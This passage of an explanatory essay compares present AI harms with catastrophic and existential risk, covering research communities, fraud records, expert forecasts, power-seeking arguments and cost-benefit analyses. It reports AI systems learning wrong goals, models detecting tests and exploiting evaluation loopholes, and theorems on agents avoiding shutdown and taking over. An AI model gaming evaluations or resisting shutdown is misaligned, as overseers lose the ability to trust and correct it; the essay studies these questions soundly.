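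The study's main finding is that the two groups rarely collaborate. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category. Roytburg and Miller also paired safety authors with ethics authors and found that a chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of the pairs. They would expect 21.5 per cent if the labels were random.

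The gap between AI safety and AI ethics research is real, but narrower than some of the figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the two fields fragile because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between them. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with the divide between safety and ethics. Also, 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

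Safety and ethics can also be separate fields without competing for people or money. Krakovna argued that they attract different people, since somebody who cares most about social justice is more likely to study biased algorithms than superintelligence. Krakovna also argued that donors who give money to prevent a future catastrophe would seldom have spent it on present problems, and compared the funding to two growing pies that hardly overlap. This reasonably described a very small field that depended on a few committed donors, but it fits governments less well. The UK's Alignment Project, which Loi and colleagues cite, draws on public as well as philanthropic money, and the government could have spent the public share on inspectors instead.

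Loi and colleagues also report that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. That figure comes from a 2023 overview, so it is a poor guide to current spending. Even an up-to-date total for safety research could not show that money was diverted from present harms, because that depends on where the money would have gone otherwise.

The running example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a tenth of B's budget would otherwise have gone to A, and that the rest would never have reached people harmed by AI. If A's benefits shrink in proportion to its budget, B costs 1,000 of the lives that A would have saved, and the break-even reduction falls to

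0.1 × 10,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000000125

or 0.125 in a million, a tenth of the original figure. The other nine tenths of the budget is not free, however. If the donors would have spent it on malaria nets, B must also do more good than the nets. Showing that research on catastrophe takes nothing from AI ethics would answer AlgorithmWatch, but it wouldn't show that the research is worth its cost.

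### The attention of lawmakers

Distraction is most plausible in politics, because a legislature can deal with only so many bills. As an example of influence, Loi and colleagues cite an Open Philanthropy fellowship that in 2022 placed Max Katz with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement gave funders worried about catastrophe a route into the Senate, but the example doesn't establish what Katz advised or what Heinrich would have done without the advice.

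Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested the causal claim by setting it out in premises. In their version, critics believe that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation;
- it lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
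- it leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.

A further premise is that these effects distract people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would lead to neglect of those harms.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT explains this growth better than concern about catastrophe does, since the release attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. They also think executives are prominent in the debate because they already had money and power. Tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates too, usually by playing down risks.

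Their evidence on how companies frame the discussion is weaker. They note that Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and that Google took the feature offline. A company in the middle of a scandal has little choice about what to discuss, so this example is weak evidence of what its lobbyists raise when there is no scandal.

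Swoboda and colleagues have better examples from legislation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller systems. The Biden administration's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues concede that the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk. But Fearnley and Habli (2025) point out in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the summit's discussion paper listed bias and disruption to labour markets alongside misuse and loss of control.

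These cases refute the claim that fear of extinction has driven present harms off the political agenda. They all date from 2024 or earlier, though, and they don't show whether lawmakers would have done more for present victims if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, which is fair given the critics' evidence. But their own explanations also rest mostly on plausibility, and one co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 call for a pause. Their reconstruction also makes the critics' case harder to prove than necessary, because critics don't have to defend all four effects. It would be enough if politicians neglected present harms because they were busy with future ones.

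Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. Someone worried about present harm may want developers to remove biased and abusive text from their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves nothing.

Immediate problems can also draw attention away from long-term risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, recall that during the COVID-19 pandemic some writers warned of governments neglecting climate change and nuclear weapons because they had a more immediate crisis to handle. A politician who faces an election in two years also has a reason to prioritize problems that voters can already see.

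### When present harms add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe, whereas the distraction claim treats the two as competing concerns. In the usual story, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive", a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. In the "accumulative" story, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Climate change is similar, since no single emission does much damage but the total may do a great deal.

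Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and criminals use badly protected household devices to attack power and communication networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash, and people riot. Distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system in the scenario could have destroyed civilisation, but each failure makes the next harder to contain.

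One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic showed how quickly a crisis can spread, but it didn't cause a permanent collapse, and connected countries can also send each other help. The scenario describes a possible route to catastrophe but gives little reason to think it likely.

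Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make the more modest claim that current AI is an existential "risk factor", meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, even if it could not cause one directly. For example, algorithms that spread falsehoods about vaccines could weaken the response to a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19. An AI arms race could increase the danger of nuclear war and lead developers to neglect safety. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which would be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived.

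Loi and colleagues propose a similar chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, and weaker democracy leaves society unable to cooperate against existential threats. They call this about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI and complain that longtermists give it far less attention. They suspect bias, but admit that this needs empirical research. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* also draws on Kasirzadeh to argue that debates about AI safety should consider a wider range of mechanisms.

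If these links are real, some work against present harm also reduces existential risk. But Kasirzadeh grants that not every social risk has existential implications, and a chatbot's bad advice about a drug dose probably wouldn't contribute to the collapse of civilisation. Suppose measure A's inspectors also lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in a billion. That would add 8 expected lives to the 10,000 they already save. Protecting power grids from AI-driven attacks might save far more lives this way.

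The two routes to catastrophe also require different safeguards, which would compete for money. Kasirzadeh recommends central, international control of the most advanced AI to guard against the decisive route, and a network of bodies to guard against the accumulative one. These bodies would watch for growing weaknesses in particular sectors, much as financial regulators watch for signs of a banking crisis.

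### One field or two?

If present and future harms are connected, perhaps the same people should study them. A field's boundaries affect who gets grants, who reviews papers and whom governments consult. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) want AI safety to include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They reject the common practice of reserving the term for research on catastrophes caused by future systems.

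One reason Harding and Kirk-Giannini give for a single broad field is that very different harms can have the same cause. Training text can lead a language model to produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions, so learning to prevent one may help researchers prevent the other. They therefore want shared conferences, and they want companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Researchers and funders would rank projects by how much harm they expected each one to prevent, whatever the kind. The field would still leave out parts of AI ethics that are not mainly about reducing harm, such as the question of who may legitimately hold power over others.

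Fearnley and Habli are more ambivalent about a broad meaning of "safety". They start from traditional safety engineering, which dealt mainly with harm to health, property and the environment. People now also apply "safety" to injustice, to human extinction and to milder harms such as anxiety and loneliness. Fearnley and Habli call this "concept creep", a term from psychology. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child, but it now also covers single incidents, adults at work and behaviour online.

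By this account, both camps have broadened the meaning of "safety", so neither can fairly accuse the other of hijacking the word. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the change is good or bad overall. A broader concept encourages risk managers to look for more kinds of harm and developers to specify which ones a safety case covers. It may also have contributed to quarrels within the field, and psychologists worry that stretching a term can make the gravest cases seem trivial. When a company announces a larger "safety team", outsiders need to know which harms the new staff will try to prevent, since these could be anything from low moods to mass deaths.

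Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that work on catastrophe would suffer in a merged field. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it wouldn't. Their reply depends on the field being able to judge such projects accurately, yet they acknowledge that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. Reviewers might therefore choose the chatbot inspectors because their results are visible, even if research on controlling advanced AI would prevent more harm in expectation. A separate field for catastrophic risk reduces that bias, but it also allows weak research to avoid comparison with programmes that are known to save lives.

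## How large are the two kinds of risk, and how reliable are the estimates?

The running example assumes we know that measure A saves 10,000 lives and how much measure B lowers the chance of catastrophe. A real regulator would start with neither number. It would find incomplete records of present harm, and its evidence about catastrophe would be mostly the opinions of people who disagree with each other.

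### What the records show about present harm

Some of the best figures are for fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints about internet crime, has a separate section on AI for the first time. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 of the complaints referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. These complaints accounted for about 2 per cent of all complaints in 2025 and 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion lost.

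The true cost is probably higher. The FBI finds these cases through keywords in victims' statements, and it told *The Register* that it may be missing some, as Shadow AI Watch notes. A victim who never realised that a relative's voice on the phone was cloned won't mention AI. Many victims report nothing, so AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, thinks the official losses are likely only a fraction of the real ones. But a keyword search can also overcount, because a person who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme might well mention AI even if the criminals never used it. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI total, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

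The regulator also needs to know how much of the loss AI caused, since criminals stole from people online long before chatbots. One way to estimate this is to compare forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert predicted that losses reported to the FBI would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The $24 billion difference is an estimate of what faster AI would add. However, it is only a forecast, and it leaves out any losses AI would cause even if it progressed slowly.

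Deaths and injuries are harder to count. Public databases of AI incidents draw largely on news reports, so their totals rise with journalists' interest as well as with actual harm. It is also often unclear whether AI caused the harm. Suppose a man with chest pain follows a chatbot's advice to rest, and dies. His death certificate will record a heart attack. Even if his family finds the conversation, nobody can be sure that he would otherwise have called an ambulance, or that it would have saved him. Incident databases also omit people who are alive because a chatbot gave them good advice.

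The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem with scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. These harms are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. The report also notes that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness. Even a small share could be many people, since one per cent of 30 million users would be 300,000. Early evidence shows no effect on overall employment, although demand for early-career workers may be falling in some occupations, such as writing. This edition is not a full account of present harm because it leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered.

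### Deaths, dollars and everything else

Even perfect records would not give a single total, because present harms have no common unit. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives more than a million deaths, or losses of more than $100 billion, as examples of catastrophic harm. These figures were not meant as exchange rates, but treating them that way would value a life at $2 billion in the first study and $100,000 in the second.

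US transport officials value a life at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million a life, all the AI-related fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 is equivalent to about 89 deaths, while measure A saves 1,000 lives a year. This comparison is a useful rough guide to scale, but it ignores the victims' shame and fear and gives no way to put a dollar value on a wrongful arrest or a biased prison sentence.

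### Forecasts of catastrophe

The highest recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons, over five years. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 per cent or more if governments and companies took no new precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five of the risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

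MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts a loss of $100 billion, or a collapse of privacy or democratic norms, as a catastrophe, so its probabilities are not estimates of extinction. They are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave only a 62 per cent chance to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, even by 2050. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the 18 risks overlap heavily or the experts in the MIT study were thinking mainly of harms such as lost privacy.

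Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also estimated the chance of a much worse event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. It did so for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 per cent. An overall forecast therefore depends on how likely each scenario is, and those probabilities are easy to get wrong. The Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, because it had reported answers to a question about the panel's future opinions as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios.

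Individual forecasts vary widely around the median. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half the variation in the panel's early forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Forecasts differ even more between people chosen because they disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put it at 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12 per cent.

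Older surveys show a similar pattern. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 per cent for experts and 0.38 per cent for superforecasters. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no date specified. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the researchers' answers with those of the audience at a Harvard event, who gave an average of about 50 per cent on a similar question. People who attend a talk on extinction are not a random sample, and experts who answer surveys about it may also be unrepresentative, though this is less of a concern.

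Superforecasters have the better record, but they earned it on questions that events soon settled. Nobody has a record of forecasting 2100.

### Why the experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Their beliefs formed two clusters. Some see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off. Others see it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Of all respondents, 35 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 51 per cent expected drives for self-preservation to emerge. 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent called those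 risks overstated.

The least worried experts knew least about AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the subject's central ideas. Field concludes that advocates should start by explaining their concepts. That may help, but the causation could run the other way, since people who think a worry is silly don't usually read much about it. The most worried experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. The sample is also small, because only a tenth of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship.

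*Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast interviews, finds that speakers on opposite sides of the extinction debate disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, but rarely about present facts. Values and definitions play a much larger part in arguments about AI companions. Evidence can in principle settle a dispute about forecasts, but months of structured discussion between opposing experts have brought little agreement, and the decisive evidence may come too late to use.

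### 2027 or 2050?

Some of the disagreement is about when advanced AI will arrive. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050.

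These milestones differ because an AI could do the work of the best AI researchers and still be a poor lawyer. To count as AGI under the Institute's definition, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It must also be on sale, and more than half the panel must agree that it exists. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the forecast gives a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance that it comes by 2050. The overall chance of AGI is therefore about 20 per cent by 2039 and roughly 40 per cent by 2050.

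The definitions explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is comparable to the Institute's, and the two groups disagree about it.

There are reasons to be cautious about both groups' forecasts. The AI Futures Project barely changed its dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), then made them much earlier in its next update, in November. Its researchers had moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026). The Institute's experts seem to have underestimated progress on at least one nearer-term question. In spring 2026 they expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person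 3.4 hours. A model from Anthropic had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038, but that he can't rule out its arrival within nine months. He wants governments to prepare for both early and late dates. If the early dates are right, the "long-term" danger falls well inside the ten years over which measure A saves its 10,000 lives. The dates also affect which kind of measure B is worth funding, because a ten-year research programme would finish too late to help with a system that arrives in two years.

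### The case for doubt

Dates matter much less if powerful AI would not be dangerous. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes one of the main arguments that it would be. Instrumental convergence is the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A machine built to cure cancer and a machine built to sell shoes would both benefit from money, computers and freedom from interference. The worry is that a capable enough machine would therefore take them and leave people powerless.

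Thorstad separates three claims that this argument tends to run together:

- power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them;
- many intelligent agents would therefore seek power;
- many would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last claim implies catastrophe, and it does not follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI would have to care remarkably little about humanity to accept its ruin in exchange for more power.

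Defenders of the argument reply that training might produce such an AI by accident. Researchers have seen systems learn the wrong goal. One system was rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry to it, and it put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys and then began collecting keys for their own sake. Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems, and that a slightly wrong goal is very different from indifference to human survival. Language models understand what people want far better. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible should give everybody tumours to speed up the research, and it rejected the idea.

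That test is weak evidence, because a model may give a decent answer in conversation and act differently when it works alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Cheating on a test is not an attempt to seize power, but it means good behaviour under questioning proves little.

Other researchers have tried to prove that AI would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. In a toy version, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for ever, or enter a room and stay in whichever of two states it prefers. Three different rewards can be assigned to these three states in six ways. The highest reward is in the room in four of the six, so most assignments favour staying switched on.

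Thorstad has three objections. First, the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, and an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering anybody. Second, the danger would be easy to remove. Designers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's method of counting states, most agents would choose Dreamland. If that seems absurd, then counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. Third, nobody trains an AI by shuffling rewards at random. It isn't a matter of luck that most people wouldn't rob an old lady at a crossing, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

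The objections to the theorem seem strong. They show that a leading argument fails to establish its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. They also don't address other routes to catastrophe, such as a deliberate attack with a weapon that AI helped to design. Someone who estimated the danger at 5 per cent based on this argument alone should lower that estimate, but Thorstad doesn't suggest by how much.

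### How much evidence is enough?

Thorstad thinks that so much political concern needs a correspondingly strong argument behind it. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the threat aside and demands an exceptionally strong case from them, because wrongly dismissing a threat to everyone would be far worse than wrongly worrying about it. Similarly, emergency doctors test many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, since a missed heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary test, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

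Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten humanity, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

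One objection is that the probabilities for AI are guesses. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials either, and that we have to use rough figures because doing nothing is also a choice. Another objection is that the principle would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

This last reply makes Price's case depend on the forecasts, and a forecast is weak evidence if the argument behind it fails. Still, Price and Thorstad are less opposed than they seem, because a small but credible chance of disaster is a good reason to investigate, and Thorstad's paper is a serious investigation. How much money to then spend on reducing the danger is a separate question.

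### Both risks in one unit

Expected deaths per year give a rough common unit. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance per decade that AI kills all 8 billion people. Then

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 / 10 = 800,000 expected deaths a year

which is 800 times what measure A prevents. The published forecasts allow the same calculation. The table below assumes a constant population, spreads each risk evenly over the period and, where the forecast was for more than 10 per cent of people dying, counts only 800 million deaths.

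| Who answered | Event | Median probability | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% | 220,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 390,000 |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | 1.1 million |
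| Experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 3.1 million |

Even on the superforecasters' estimate, the figures for the whole century are far larger than the recorded harm from AI today. But they are averages over possible futures, and in most of those futures no one dies in an AI catastrophe. The figures also depend on the period covered. On the superforecasters' figure, a measure that protected people only until 2030 could save at most 8,000 expected lives even if it removed the danger completely, which is fewer than measure A saves.

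### Can anyone measure one part in a million?

If the danger over the decade is 0.1 per cent, the break-even reduction of 1.25 in a million is 1/800 of that danger. A researcher would have to watch about 5 billion worlds with B and 5 billion without it, for ten years each, to detect so small a change with ordinary statistical confidence.

Expert forecasts are also too coarse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters predicted the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how safeguards would change it. This is the right kind of question for measure B, but most people can't make distinctions much finer than a tenth of a percentage point, which is 800 times the break-even reduction.

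Breaking the problem into parts makes the reasoning clearer but doesn't make the estimate much more precise. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) lists four ways in which humanity could survive: the most powerful AI systems prove too hard to build, governments ban them, their goals turn out to be compatible with human survival, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Reasonable people could put the chance that each fails, once the earlier ones have failed, at either 50 per cent or 10 per cent. The first guess makes the chance of destruction 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent. The second makes it 0.01 per cent, which is more than 600 times smaller.

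The regulator doesn't need B's exact effect, only a judgement about which side of break-even it falls on. Suppose that B is a thousandth of all the research on controlling AI, that this research will together halve the danger, and that an existential catastrophe would kill everyone. If the worried group's 20 per cent is right, B's average share of the reduction is

0.2 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.0001

or 100 in a million, eighty times break-even. With the sceptics' 0.12 per cent it is 0.6 in a million, about half of break-even, and measure A is the better choice. The disagreement between experts is therefore large enough to reverse the decision, even before anyone questions the guess that research will halve the danger. Measure A's 10,000 lives would be an estimate too, and it might be wrong by a factor of five. The estimate for B could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without anybody ever finding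 out, which is why some decision theorists prefer rules that don't require a probability at all.

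## What follows if only people alive today count?

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about whose lives to count. The running example fits what philosophers call a "person-affecting" view, used here to mean that only the interests of people who already exist count. An AI catastrophe would also kill people who exist now, so the break-even reduction stays at 1.25 in a million on this view. The view therefore gives no extra support to measure A, which helps present patients, although someone who distrusts arguments about the far future might expect it to.

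It may even be lower if years of life matter and not just lives. Suppose the patients whom A saves are mostly old or ill and have 10 years left on average, while a typical person has 40. Then A saves 100,000 years of life, and the break-even reduction is

100,000 / (8,000,000,000 × 40) ≈ 0.0000003

or about 0.3 in a million, a quarter of the original figure.

Concern for people alive today can justify large sacrifices to prevent an AI catastrophe. It can also justify accepting a high chance of one, because those same people will die of something else unless someone finds a way to save them.

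### The price of a 1 per cent risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the usual US figure of $10 million a life to the risk of extinction. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is then worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

per person, which is more than the yearly US gross domestic product (GDP) of about $85,000 per person. If the danger lies somewhere in the next two decades, the sum comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 6 per cent of GDP. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, compares this with COVID-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those it infected, though he grants that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount.

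The $100,000 is what it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. How much to spend in practice depends on what the money can achieve, and Jones's model has three main inputs for this:

- the base risk, which is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything (1 per cent in the main case);
- the share of that risk that money could ever remove (half);
- the effectiveness of spending, meaning the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a full year's GDP on it (also half).

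With these inputs, spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, and spending a second year's lowers it to 0.625 per cent. No amount of money gets it below 0.5 per cent. Jones assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of those years. Halving the base risk lowers the best share to 8.3 per cent.

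Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 2 per cent for the base risk and 5 to 20 years for the time left. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. In 65 per cent of the runs it was at least 1 per cent of GDP, which in the US is more than $310 billion a year, and in 33 per cent it was zero. When the base risk could be as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

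### When the best spending is zero

Spending nothing is best in the model when even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones's approximate condition for this is

effectiveness × years of spending × willingness to pay < 1

where willingness to pay is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case it is 0.6, after some allowance for the years of life that people will already have used up when the danger arrives. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If money is five times less effective, the product falls to 0.6 and the best spending is zero. The same happens if the base risk is only 0.1 per cent.

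However, these results are hard to reconcile with the model's own inputs. Spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. Yet the best spending in the model is about 1.6 years' GDP over the decade. The discrepancy seems to come from the "years of spending" in the condition. The model counts the full effect of ten years of spending on the risk but subtracts only one year's lost consumption. Without that factor of ten, the product is 0.3 and the best spending in the main case is zero. Jones presented the same simulation results again in August 2025.

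The simpler argument from the value of life survives this problem. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per American, so it pays for itself if it lowers each person's chance of death by

$8,500 / $10,000,000 = 0.00085

or 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk. That is a demanding standard, but the calculation counts only American lives. A person-affecting view that treats everyone alive equally would also count the other 95 per cent of humanity, who would be safer at no extra cost. With all 8 billion lives valued at $10 million, the required reduction is about 0.004 percentage points.

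Jones's assumption about effectiveness may also be too pessimistic for the first few billion dollars. Jones guesses what spending an entire year's GDP would achieve and works back to smaller sums, but the best opportunities may be cheap because the field has received little money so far. Nobody has measured how effective such spending would be either, and this affects the result more than the exact value of a life does.

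### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar case that covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. They borrow Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

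1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.17

or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk stays constant. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population that will stay below 9 billion until 2035. An American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is therefore about 1 per cent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

At $10 million a life, a programme that costs each American $100 is worth having if it lowers that 1 per cent risk by a thousandth, to 0.999 per cent. Shulman and Thornley think many available programmes would do enough to justify their cost. For pandemics, they suggest measures such as better protective equipment, safer laboratories and prototype vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses. These measures are easier to assess than research on controlling AI, and they call their AI estimates the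 most speculative of the three. AI accounts for more than half of their total risk, so someone sceptical of AI risk would have to lower the 1 per cent estimate considerably.

They prefer this argument to one based on future generations because it limits how much a government should spend. Under cost-benefit analysis, spending should stop when the next reduction in risk costs more than it is worth to the people who pay for it. A government that gave overwhelming weight to all future people might impose extreme costs on its citizens for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters wouldn't accept that.

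The same test changes the regulator's problem. At $10 million a life, the 10,000 lives that measure A saves are worth $100 billion. Suppose A and B cost $1 billion each. Then A is an excellent purchase, and B is worth its price if it lowers the chance of extinction by

$1 billion / ($10 million × 8 billion) = 0.0000000125

or 1.25 in 100 million. That is a hundredth of the break-even reduction. If B's effect lies between the two figures, A is the better choice, but B is still worth buying. A regulator in that position should fund A and then ask the finance ministry for another billion.

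### A gamble on 1,400 years

Shulman, Thornley and Jones treat an AI catastrophe as a loss to prevent, but don't ask what people would lose if nobody built advanced AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) addresses that question. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and a superintelligent system might find cures. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette. He compares it instead to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

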